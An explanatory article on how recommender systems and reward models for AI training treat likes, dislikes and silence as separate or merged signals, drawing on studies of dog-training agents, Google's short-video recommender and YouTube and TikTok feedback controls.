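# Active Disapproval and Absence of Approval as Separate Signals for Training AI

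## Approval, objection and silence as three kinds of response

Active disapproval and absence of approval are different responses to what a computer system shows a person. Someone watching a video in an app can like it, report it, or scroll past it. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can similarly give it a thumbs-up, give it a thumbs-down, or just type the next question. Companies use these responses to decide what to recommend and how to train AI models, and many systems reduce all three to one number. A post that bored everyone may then get the same score as one that delighted some people and frightened others.

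An *approval* is a recorded positive response, such as a like, a heart or a thumbs-up. An *objection* is a recorded negative response, such as a dislike, a report, a thumbs-down or a "harmful" label. *Silence* means that the system recorded neither, whatever the reason. All three terms describe what was recorded, not what the person felt. A viewer who closes the app because a video disgusts them has been silent, and a viewer who taps the heart by accident has approved. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Kim, Hwang and Park, 2026), a study of recommender systems (the software that picks what a person sees next), represents the three as +1, −1 and a question mark. The question mark suits silence because silence has far more possible explanations than approval or objection.

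### What silence can hide

A person may not have responded to an item because they never saw it. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, give the example of a diner in New York who has not visited a certain restaurant. The missing visit may reveal something about the diner's taste if the restaurant is also in New York, but almost nothing if it is in Las Vegas. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) formalizes this point by treating a click as requiring both that the user saw the item and that it suited them, so a recorded zero can mean that either condition failed.

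Many people who did see the item stay silent because they have no strong view. *CoNRec* (2026), a paper on predicting what users will dislike, takes a missing positive response to mean neutrality more often than dislike, and concludes that inverting a predictor of likes does not produce a good predictor of dislikes. Other people stay silent because they are content. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages to a chatbot contain positive feedback, because satisfied people often end the conversation instead.

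Silence can also express displeasure. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media apps. Twenty said they deliberately ignored or swiped past posts so the app would show them fewer like those. Only three had reported a post or user and two had blocked someone, in response to content they found offensive or inappropriate. One participant avoided the "Not interested" button because she believed too many clicks might keep a post from people who needed it.

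People may also stay silent because rating a response takes effort. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A language model judged the tone of what they typed next and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, or some 2,500. The tone labels contain errors (they matched human judgement in 85% of a small sample of negative cases), but even if all 200 ratings were negative, they could account for no more than about a tenth of the turns that visibly annoyed developers.

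In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users. Several of the less experienced ones said they did not know they could respond at all. The experienced users had other reasons for not responding. They had not checked the answer closely enough to judge it, or they could see that it was wrong but found it hard to explain why, or they thought it would be quicker to fix the problem themselves.

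*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month of viewing on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. About 29% of users objected to at least one video by clicking "Do not recommend" or "Report", and more than 95% of those users objected to fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. Nearly 9% of the users who objected did so on a second encounter with a video, after letting it pass on the first. The paper suggests that these users had skipped the video the first time or had found the menus too much trouble. The viewing times favour skipping, since most of the users who stayed silent at first had barely watched the video. The first encounter lasted half a second on average, and at least three quarters of such encounters registered no watch time, while the second lasted almost eleven seconds.

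### Explicit and implicit feedback

Researchers commonly divide responses into *explicit feedback*, which a person gives on purpose, and *implicit feedback*, which a system infers from behaviour such as watching, skipping or buying, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Li and colleagues class a like as implicit. *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) counts only ratings as explicit and even pressing "dislike" as implicit. If the distinction depends on whether the person meant to give feedback, likes, dislikes and reports are all explicit, and skips and viewing times are implicit.

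Approval and objection, as defined above, are both explicit. A skip is a form of silence because it records neither. A system may still infer something from a skip, and the swipers Li and colleagues interviewed hoped it would.

### Comparisons, reward models and RLHF

Chatbot developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but they more often train on *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. People find comparing responses easier than writing an ideal answer, and it works for qualities such as tone or tact that have no single correct version.

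The comparisons are used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, usually with a penalty that limits how far it moves from its starting point. In this last step, the reward model scores each response in place of a person, and it has had no chance to learn anything that people's recorded choices left out.

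To get from choices to scores, developers generally use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

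The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of −5 and −6, and adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction. Comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. These differences don't provide a *zero point*, the score that would separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A labeller who has to choose between two bad answers still picks a winner, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often only the better of the two and may be wrong.

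### Three ways of merging

*Merging* means reducing approval, objection and silence to one number or two labels, so that at least two of them become indistinguishable. Systems do this in three main ways.

Some recommender systems count silence as a negative label. They need examples of what a person does not want, but explicit objections are scarce, so the traditional solution, according to Ma and colleagues, is to draw negative examples from all the items the person has never interacted with. A widely used training method then pushes the score of each item the user chose above the score of a randomly drawn item they did not. Its formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model, with the untouched item treated as the loser of a comparison the user never made. The user would have enjoyed some of these items. Liang and colleagues call the assumption that unclicked means disliked "mistaken",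 and their method estimates, for every missing click, how likely the person is to have seen the item.

Other systems drop objections or count them as silence. This can happen in the evaluation metric even when the training data keep the signals separate. Recall, a standard measure for recommenders, is the share of a user's liked items that appear in a list of, say, twenty recommendations. Kim and colleagues point out that recall and similar measures give disliked and unseen items the same value, zero. A list of five liked items and fifteen the user has never seen scores the same as a list of five liked items and fifteen the user has disliked.

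The third way is to subtract objections from approvals. Kim and colleagues propose "signed" measures, which repair the old ones by subtracting an adjustable penalty for each disliked item in the list. With the penalty at zero, the result is the same as the old measure. At one, the default, a dislike cancels a like. They suggest a higher setting for news feeds and advertising, where a bad experience does more harm, and a lower one where the aim is to help people discover things. Subtraction makes objections count, but it also lets approvals cancel them.

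### The same thousand viewers, scored three ways

Suppose that 1,000 people watch each of three items, so that nobody's silence comes from never having seen it.

| Item | Approvals | Objections | Silence | Positive share if silence counts as negative | Net score (approvals minus objections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 300 | 200 | 500 | 30% | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% | 0 |

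Net score is the same for A and B, although nobody objected to A and one viewer in five objected to B. It does separate A from C, but it gives C a zero, the same score an item would get if all 1,000 viewers had scrolled past without reacting. Counting only approvals gives A and C the same score and puts B well ahead of both. Treating silence as a negative label produces the same ranking as counting approvals, but does so by counting A's 900 silent viewers as opponents, although none of them objected.

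A heavier penalty for objections changes which items tie. If each objection cancels two approvals, A still scores 100, but B and C tie at −100. If each cancels one and a half, A, B and C all get different scores, but B scores zero, the same as the item that everyone ignored.

How much this matters depends on what the objections are about. If B's 200 objectors found it dull, a tie with A may be fair, since B pleased three times as many people. But if they reported B for encouraging dangerous dieting, the enjoyment of 300 other viewers does nothing for them, yet a net score still offsets their objections against those approvals, at a rate chosen by whoever set the penalty. A recommender that maximises net score would promote B as readily as A. Training a language model on such scores would not discourage whatever B's objectors had complained about, and training it on approvals alone would encourage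 more of it.

Objections are still an imperfect measure of harm, because they miss people who were upset but swiped on without objecting, and include people who were only bored. Platforms often give users separate buttons for "I don't want this" and "this is harmful". De Toni and colleagues criticise research that ignores this difference by treating any rating below a threshold, such as three stars out of five, as a sign of unwanted or harmful content. Viewing time doesn't solve the problem either. On Kuaishou, the videos that users objected to had much the same pattern of watch time as the rest.

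### Information, learning and remedy

Whether merging objection with silence does real damage depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the two carry different information. If people objected and stayed silent for the same reasons, pooling the responses would lose nothing. The second is whether merging changes what a system learns. It might not if, for instance, the items that draw objections also draw few approvals, so that every scoring rule ranks them low. The third is whether keeping the signals apart leads to a better system, which it may not do even if the answer to the first two questions is yes.

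Kim and colleagues found that recommender methods designed to treat likes and dislikes as separate inputs often failed to rank an item a user liked above one the same user disliked. They tested six such methods on five datasets. On four of the datasets, the methods ranked the liked item higher 46% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the fifth, which has almost six negative responses for every positive one, results ranged from 17% to 92%. The methods' internal representations still held information about the distinction. For one method, on a set of music CD ratings, a simple classifier that read these representations told likes from dislikes with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for the method's own ranking and 0.5 for chance. The last step, which reduced everything the method had learned about a user and an item to a single ranking score, discarded most of the difference. The researchers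 recovered some of it by adding a training objective for telling likes from dislikes and using that prediction to adjust the final ranking, with no loss on the conventional measures.

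## What a human trainer's silence means

Silence is easiest to interpret when one person sees everything a learner does and can respond to each action. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) created this situation online by having people train an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. The dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The dog had to learn the right direction for each point separately, because the software had no information about where the points were.

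The researchers expected people to differ in when they stayed silent. Many dog trainers hand out treats and rarely punish, so a missing treat signals a mistake to their dogs. If a trainer only punished, silence would signal that the dog had done well.

The researchers sorted training sessions into four strategies, based on whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

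| Strategy | Responds to most correct actions | Responds to most incorrect actions | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteers came from a university and from dog-training forums. One study had 126 volunteers, of whom only 71 finished training a dog, and a second had 43, of whom only 26 finished. The paid workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, and some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The 2015 article lists 444 participants for these paid tasks. *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier paper by Loftin, Peng and colleagues with the same session counts, lists 211.

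In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. The paid workers could also earn a bonus for an accurate agent, which may have affected how they trained it.

### From silence to a probability

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The first, μ⁺, is the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action they judge correct. The second, μ⁻, is the probability that they stay silent after an action they judge incorrect. The third, ε, is the probability that they misjudge the action. Together these give the chance of silence after each kind of action:

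P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds that the action was right by the ratio of these two chances.

The meaning of a trainer's silence depends on how often the trainer is silent after correct and incorrect actions. Suppose a learner starts with a 50% belief that its action was right, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the trainer is silent after 10% of correct actions and 80% of incorrect ones, silence multiplies the odds by 10/80, which makes them 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. If the two rates are reversed, the belief rises to 89%. If they are equal, it stays at 50%. A learner that doesn't know these rates therefore can't tell from silence whether to repeat the action or drop it.

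Rewards and punishments are less ambiguous than silence. In the same model, a trainer rewards a correct action with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) and an incorrect one with probability ε(1 − μ⁺). The ratio of the two is (1 − ε)/ε, because the term for the trainer's strategy, 1 − μ⁺, cancels. If trainers misjudge 5% of actions, a reward raises a 50% belief that the action was correct to 95%, and a punishment lowers it to 5%, whatever the trainer's strategy.

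### SABL and I-SABL

The researchers built two learning algorithms on this model. The simpler one, *Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning* (SABL), starts by giving every action the same probability of being right in each situation, so each of the dog's four directions starts at 25%. When a rat appears, the dog runs in the direction with the highest probability, and the trainer responds or stays silent. For each direction, SABL calculates how likely that response or silence would be if that direction were right. It multiplies the direction's probability by the result, then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%.

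If the dog runs left and the trainer with the 10% and 80% rates stays silent, the probability that left is correct falls from 25% to 4%, and the probabilities for the other three directions rise to 32% each. The next time a rat appears at that point, the dog will try one of those three. If the rates were reversed, the same silence would raise the probability for left to 73%.

SABL needs the trainer's two silence rates in advance. *Inferring SABL* (I-SABL) estimates them during training. Suppose rewards and punishments have already established the right direction for five of the twelve points. The trainer's responses at those five points show how often the trainer stays silent after correct actions and after incorrect ones, and these rates help interpret silence at the other seven.

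I-SABL estimates the rates and the right actions together, using a method called expectation maximisation. It begins with a random guess at the right action for every situation. Given that guess, it weighs every combination of silence rates between 0 and 1 by how well the combination fits the trainer's responses so far. It then makes a new guess by choosing, in each situation, the action with the highest value of

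α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts cover the trainer's past responses to that action in that situation. It repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. The weight α is positive as long as trainers are right more often than wrong. The weight β is negative if the trainer seems to be silent mostly after mistakes, positive if they seem to be silent mostly after correct actions, and close to zero if there is little difference.

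This is a net score, like those in recommender systems, except that silence has its own weight, which depends on the trainer. Subtracting punishments from rewards does little harm here because one person is judging actions that have a single right answer. If the trainer both rewards and punishes the same action, one of the two responses was probably a mistake, whereas two app users who disagree about a post may both be giving their real opinions.

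### Gains in training speed

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, reports that SABL learned all twelve directions in 53% of sessions in the first volunteer study, compared with 17% and 19% for two other algorithms. Both of those algorithms treated a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and took the action with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as zero. When silence counted as zero, an action that the trainer rewarded once and then silently accepted lost value with each silence, because each zero lowered its average.

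However, SABL also ignored silence, because the researchers had set its two silence rates equal. Its lead is therefore not evidence that interpreting silence helps, and must have come from other differences, such as treating each response as evidence about the right action instead of as a number to average.

The second volunteer study tested whether interpreting silence helps by comparing I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignored it. I-SABL learned all twelve directions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer actions to do so. The two reached 50% and 75% accuracy about equally fast, as one would expect if I-SABL must first gather enough rewards and punishments to infer the trainer's strategy. Conditions favoured I-SABL, since only four participants had no experience of training dogs and about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused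 strategy.

The researchers used simulated trainers to measure how much misinterpreting silence slows learning. The learner moved around a grid and had to work out which of 192 combinations of goal and obstacles the trainer had in mind. The table shows the average number of steps before the right combination became the most probable.

| Simulated trainer | SABL set to balanced (ignores silence) | SABL set to reward-focused | SABL set to punishment-focused | I-SABL |
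|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Reward-focused | 153 | 65 | Usually failed | 69 |
| Punishment-focused | 191 | Usually failed | 51 | 76 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with one-sided trainers, and interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses from the punishment-focused trainer, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one, because a trainer who only objects responds less often as the learner improves. These are best-case results because the simulated trainers followed the algorithms' own formulas exactly.

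### Where the model fails

In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer's strategy changed between the first half and the second. One participant rewarded every correct move early on and only some of them later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence was strong evidence of a mistake at the start of that session and much weaker evidence by the end, but the model uses only one pair of silence rates for the whole session.

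The learner's prior belief about a move can also matter more than the trainer's silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged moves in recorded games of Pac-Man and were silent 30% of the time on average. Software that learned from their judgements did better when it counted silence as "good" than as "bad", even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were already better than random, and labelling every move good also worked better than labelling every move bad. If a trainer is silent after 10% of good moves and 80% of bad ones, and nine moves in ten are good, then silence lowers the probability that a move was good from 90% to 53%. "Good" is still the better guess.

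People may also see a mistake and decide that responding isn't worth the effort. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes this effort in a model of someone who supervises a robot and can take over its controls. The person is likely to take over if their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by more than a set threshold, which represents the effort of intervening. The higher the threshold, the worse a mistake can be without prompting a response. Using both takeovers and silences, a robot arm learned to fit a block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while other methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

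A model that considers only the present moment misses people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in once progress had stalled. Their silence before that point doesn't show that they approved of each move.

If a supervisor objects only to danger, silence means only that nothing looked dangerous. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop when a lunar lander descended too fast near the ground. A learner rewarded only for avoiding stops kept away from the ground and never landed. The stops became useful when the researchers combined them with an earlier policy that contained some information about how to land.

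The model also has no term for a trainer who isn't looking. If the trainer with the 10% and 80% rates watches only half the time, silence follows 55% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones, and it lowers a 50% belief that an action is correct to 38% instead of 11%. I-SABL could learn these rates if the trainer looked away at random. But if the trainer left the room for several minutes, I-SABL would treat ten silences about the same action as ten separate pieces of evidence and lower the probability that the action is correct from 50% to below 1%, although the trainer saw none of it.

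Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, avoid this problem by telling the robot when someone is watching. It tries new actions while watched and otherwise keeps to actions that people have approved, if there are any. In a simulated cup-pushing task with a trainer who watched 20 rounds out of 100, this robot earned 44% more reward than one that ignored attention. The advantage shrank to 6% when the trainer watched every round. A test with ten people found no statistically significant difference.

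Even an attentive person can't judge a result they don't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the attempts that seemed to have satisfied simulated users that day. A separate model read the users' reactions and drew no conclusion from silence or other unclear reactions. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had really completed their request, and 80% of the attempts the agent learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. The approach worked better in a shopping test where users knew the outcome. For two weeks, four of five agents stayed close to the performance of agents trained on the true outcomes. But discarding unclear reactions left few examples to learn from, and by day 60 the agents did no better than agents that judged their own work.

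Most people who use a chatbot or an app resemble the inactive trainers, who were rare in the dog-training experiments. The Google developers in Nam and colleagues' logs rated only 0.6% of turns. Suppose half of the assistant's answers were bad and every rating went to a bad one. Silence would follow 98.8% of the bad answers and all of the good ones, so a single silence would raise the probability that an answer was good from 50% to only 50.3%. Meta counted silence as a negative label when it built a chatbot reward from heart reactions, which treats these users as reward-focused trainers who respond to most of the answers they like.

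## Dislikes and skips in Google's short-video recommender

People scrolling through short videos skip constantly but rarely press "dislike". In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender on each of these signals and tested the results on a short-form platform with billions of users. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Google, but the paper doesn't name the platform.

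### A baseline with no dislikes

The platform chooses videos in two stages. A *retrieval* model picks a few hundred candidates from a huge catalogue, and a *ranking* model then decides which of them the user sees. Wang and colleagues changed only the retrieval model. It summarises the user's recent history and uses the summary to give every video a score. A formula called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

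p(video) = e^(score of that video) / (sum of e^(score) over all videos)

With only two videos to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The baseline model learned only from videos that users had responded to positively. For each of these, training minimised −log p, which raises that video's score and lowers every other video's score in proportion to its own current probability. Training would therefore lower the scores of a video the user had disliked and a video the user had never seen by the same amount if the two were equally probable. The baseline left dislikes to later parts of the system.

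### The "not-to-recommend" loss

Wang and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that training minimises (the *loss*), covering videos with negative responses:

loss = −Σ r · log p (positive responses) − Σ w · log(1 − p) (negative responses)

Here 1 − p is the probability of not recommending the video. Engineers choose the weights r and w, so a dislike can count for more than a skip.

A simpler approach would be to reuse log p for disliked videos with a negative weight. This would also make those videos less likely to appear, but it would push on a video's score (its *logit*) very differently from −log(1 − p). When the score changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The loss −log(1 − p) changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p), so its push on the score is the product of these rates, p. With a weight of −1, the simpler approach has a loss of log p, which changes with p at the rate 1/p,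 so its push is 1 − p.

| Current probability of the disliked video | Downward push from −log(1 − p) | Downward push from a negative weight on log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The not-to-recommend loss pushes hardest when the model is very likely to recommend the disliked video, and almost stops once the video has become unlikely. A negative weight instead pushes hardest on videos the model would hardly ever recommend anyway, which in a huge catalogue means nearly all of them. Because log p has no lower limit, training could also keep reducing the loss forever by driving down the score of one disliked video. This would disturb other recommendations, since every video's score depends on the same summary of the user's history. Wang and colleagues note that negative rewards in reinforcement learning can cause the same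 problem.

A drawback of the gentler loss is that if the model already gave a video a low probability, a dislike changes the model very little unless w is large.

### Live tests of dislikes and skips

In the first test, the researchers trained the model on dislikes. The dislike rate on the platform's homepage fell by 2.44% compared with the baseline, and repeat dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. When they used dislikes only as input to the model, as part of the user's history, the dislike rate fell by 0.34%, which was not statistically significant. Removing disliked videos from the history lowered the rate by 0.84%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using dislikes as examples of what not to recommend.

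This training was partly designed to lower the dislike rate, so the change in dismissals, a separate way for users to reject a video, is better evidence than the change in dislikes. The researchers did not train on dismissals, yet the number of users who dismissed videos fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. In the platform's "immersive feed", the dislike rate fell by 1.10% and repeat dislikes of a creator fell by 7.10%. Unsatisfying viewing fell by 0.35% and satisfying viewing did not change, according to a model that estimates satisfaction.

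The second test used skips as negative examples in the immersive feed. Overall enjoyment, which the paper doesn't define, rose by 0.40%. The number of people using the platform for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, and the recommendations became 0.88% more diverse. Repeat skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%.

These live changes are small partly because dislikes are rare and partly because the ranking stage already responded to negative feedback. To isolate the retrieval model, Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations. Each simulated user behaved at random through 49 recommended videos. At the fiftieth, they compared two versions of the same user. Both watched for a long time, but only one then pressed "dislike". They counted how many of the next recommendations came from the same creator or group of similar videos.

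| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Change in similar content after a dislike | Change in videos by the same creator |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | None |
| As input only | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| As input and as training examples | −60.8% | −64.1% |

The model in the middle row learned only to predict positive responses, but it still recommended fewer similar videos after a dislike, presumably because people in the training data who disliked a video went on to enjoy fewer videos like it. This is evidence that a dislike provides information that watch time does not, since both versions of the user watched for a long time.

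The live tests are weaker evidence about how dislikes differ from skips. Training on dislikes reduced bad experiences without adding good ones, whereas training on skips made the feed more enjoyable overall. The researchers had expected skips to help more broadly because they are much more common and cover more of what a user doesn't want. But they reported different measures for the two tests and never tried a model that gave dislikes and skips the same weight. The results show that training on each signal helps, but not how much would be lost by treating a dislike as just another skip. They also don't measure harm, since users can dislike a video for any reason.

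### Too few objections, and a biased sample of them

Objections are rare, which limits what any loss function can do. De Toni and colleagues found that among Kuaishou users who objected to at least one video, 60% did so for fewer than one video in a thousand. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, a study by Chen, Chen and colleagues of video recommendations at the Chinese company Tencent, reports that explicit negative responses made up about 0.3% of all interactions.

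Skips are plentiful but ambiguous. According to *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well language models infer people's interests, a person may skip a video because of momentary disinterest, tiredness with that type of content, or a poor fit with what they are doing at the time. Someone who skips several cooking videos may still like cooking. Wang and colleagues' second test suggests that skips are still useful in large numbers, even if each one is weak evidence.

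The recommender also influences which objections it receives. On the shopping app Taobao, filters hide items similar to those a user has repeatedly rejected, so the user has few chances to reject them again. *CoNRec*, a paper from Alibaba, reports that a user's next objection fell into their most-disliked product category only 7% of the time. A model trained to predict the next objection would mostly learn which items the filters missed. *CoNRec* instead trained its model to predict all of a user's objections over the next seven days, which included the most-disliked category 18% of the time.

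They also found that an existing language-model recommender's success at predicting dislikes fell by 45% when they gave it a user's positive history as well as the negative one. Positive histories were at least five times as long, and the model focused on them.

### Low ratings that indicate interest

Older recommenders often made a different mistake by treating an objection as weak approval. *Fifty Shades of Ratings* (Frolov and Oseledets, 2016) demonstrated this with a common method that stores ratings in a table and fills the gaps with zeros. If a new user has rated only *Scarface*, the method computes recommendations by multiplying that rating by a fixed set of numbers. Lowering the rating from five stars to two shrinks every predicted score by the same proportion, so the user gets the same recommendations in the same order.

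Comparing users with one another doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an example from the same paper, Tom, Alice and Carol all give *Scarface* two stars, and Alice and Carol give *Toy Story* five. Bob likes *Scarface* and gives *The Godfather* five stars. A standard similarity formula still predicts that Tom will prefer *The Godfather*, scoring it 3.1 against 2.6 for *Toy Story*. The formula rates Bob as the most similar to Tom because *Scarface* makes up a larger part of Bob's ratings than of Alice's or Carol's. To fix this, Frolov and Oseledets treated each star level as a separate category, so that two stars no longer counted as a weaker version of five.

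Counting every low rating as a dislike can also be wrong. Jeong, Kang and Cho (2025), in *Leveraging Refined Negative Feedback with LLM for Recommender Systems*, describe a film fan who watched the whole *Star Trek* series and gave three of the films three stars. Systems that reduce ratings to two labels usually code one to three stars as 0, the same as films the user has never rated. Their system, ReFINe, asks a language model to compare a user's lukewarm ratings with the films that user liked. It treats the lukewarmly rated films that fit the user's tastes as approvals and pushes the rest further away.

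On a set of about 95,000 film ratings, ReFINe's top 20 recommendations included an average of 43.0% of the films each user liked. Counting three stars as positive gave 42.6%, so the language model added little. Counting every rating as positive, even one star, gave 40.8%, almost the same as the 41.0% from the usual cutoff of four stars. These figures are for recall, which doesn't measure whether disliked films entered the list, so they don't show that low ratings hardly matter.

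That blind spot may have led developers to treat dislikes as signs of interest. Kim and colleagues describe SIGformer, a 2024 recommender whose training formula has an adjustable number, β, for negative responses. Training pushes a disliked item's score above that of an item the user has never seen if β is positive, and below it if β is negative. On each of three sets of product ratings, SIGformer had the best conventional ranking scores but ranked disliked items above liked ones slightly more than half the time. On a video dataset where β was −0.2, it ranked the liked item higher 89% of the time. Two other methods did about as well on that dataset, so β may not be the reason.

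A low film rating can indicate interest because people usually choose which films to watch. The *Star Trek* fan, for example, wanted to see every *Star Trek* film. In a video feed, the recommender chooses, so a dislike is much weaker evidence that the user was interested.

### What happens when users press the buttons

Users who object to a video usually expect to see fewer like it. *Does this button work?* reports a randomised experiment in which Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube met this expectation. The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The button did nothing for some volunteers, while for others it secretly pressed one of YouTube's own controls, which Mozilla had assigned at random. Research assistants then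 judged, for 44,434 pairs of videos, whether a later recommendation resembled the rejected video.

According to Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, the rate of unwanted recommendations was 39% with the dummy button, 35% with "Dislike" or "Not interested", and 28% when the extension removed the video from the user's history. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because for most of the study Mozilla picked pairs using a model's predictions of similarity rather than at random.

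YouTube disputed the test's premise. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, a spokesperson said the controls let viewers block a video or channel but deliberately did not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Mozilla had acknowledged that one click might not justify permanently suppressing a topic, but it argued that the controls should still work for that purpose because YouTube offered users no other tool for it.

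*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports much larger effects from a smaller experiment, run in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then made 40 attempts to remove that topic from its recommendations, all using the same method.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Drop in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
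|---|---|---|
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |

The automated accounts rejected videos far more persistently than real people did. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and they could keep watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside the video being watched, and none of the methods Liu and colleagues tried had a significant effect on those. Liu and colleagues' homepage figures come from only five accounts per method and topic, with ten recommendations per account.

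Both experiments found that "Dislike" did little to remove unwanted recommendations, and many users seem to have known this. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 94% of respondents knew about the dislike button. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38% had used it to try to stop them. "Not interested" was more popular for this purpose, at 83%, but 44% of respondents had never heard of it.

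More recent evidence from TikTok also favours explicit objections over skips. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an automated account to receive cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to new accounts. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the objection outweighed the watching, which would normally have brought more cooking. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

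The effects of "Not interested" also lasted better than those of skipping. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had skipped it, but in only 5 of the 15 where the account had used "Not interested".

### Dislikes in systems from 2025 and 2026

Some newer recommenders still give a reward of 0 to every item except the one the user chose, which gets 1. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework for recommenders built like language models, describes this reward as standard. It keeps the reward and adds a penalty for wrong items, which is larger for those the model ranked highly. The penalty depends on the model's confidence, so an item the user hated can still get the same penalty as one they never saw.

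*HGenPush* (2026), a system that chooses videos for push notifications, gives objections their own values. Watching a video properly adds 2 points and a like adds 1. A very short view subtracts 2, a dislike 5 and a report 10, reflecting how serious each one is. But the system still adds the values together, as X does when it ranks posts, so ten likes cancel out a report.

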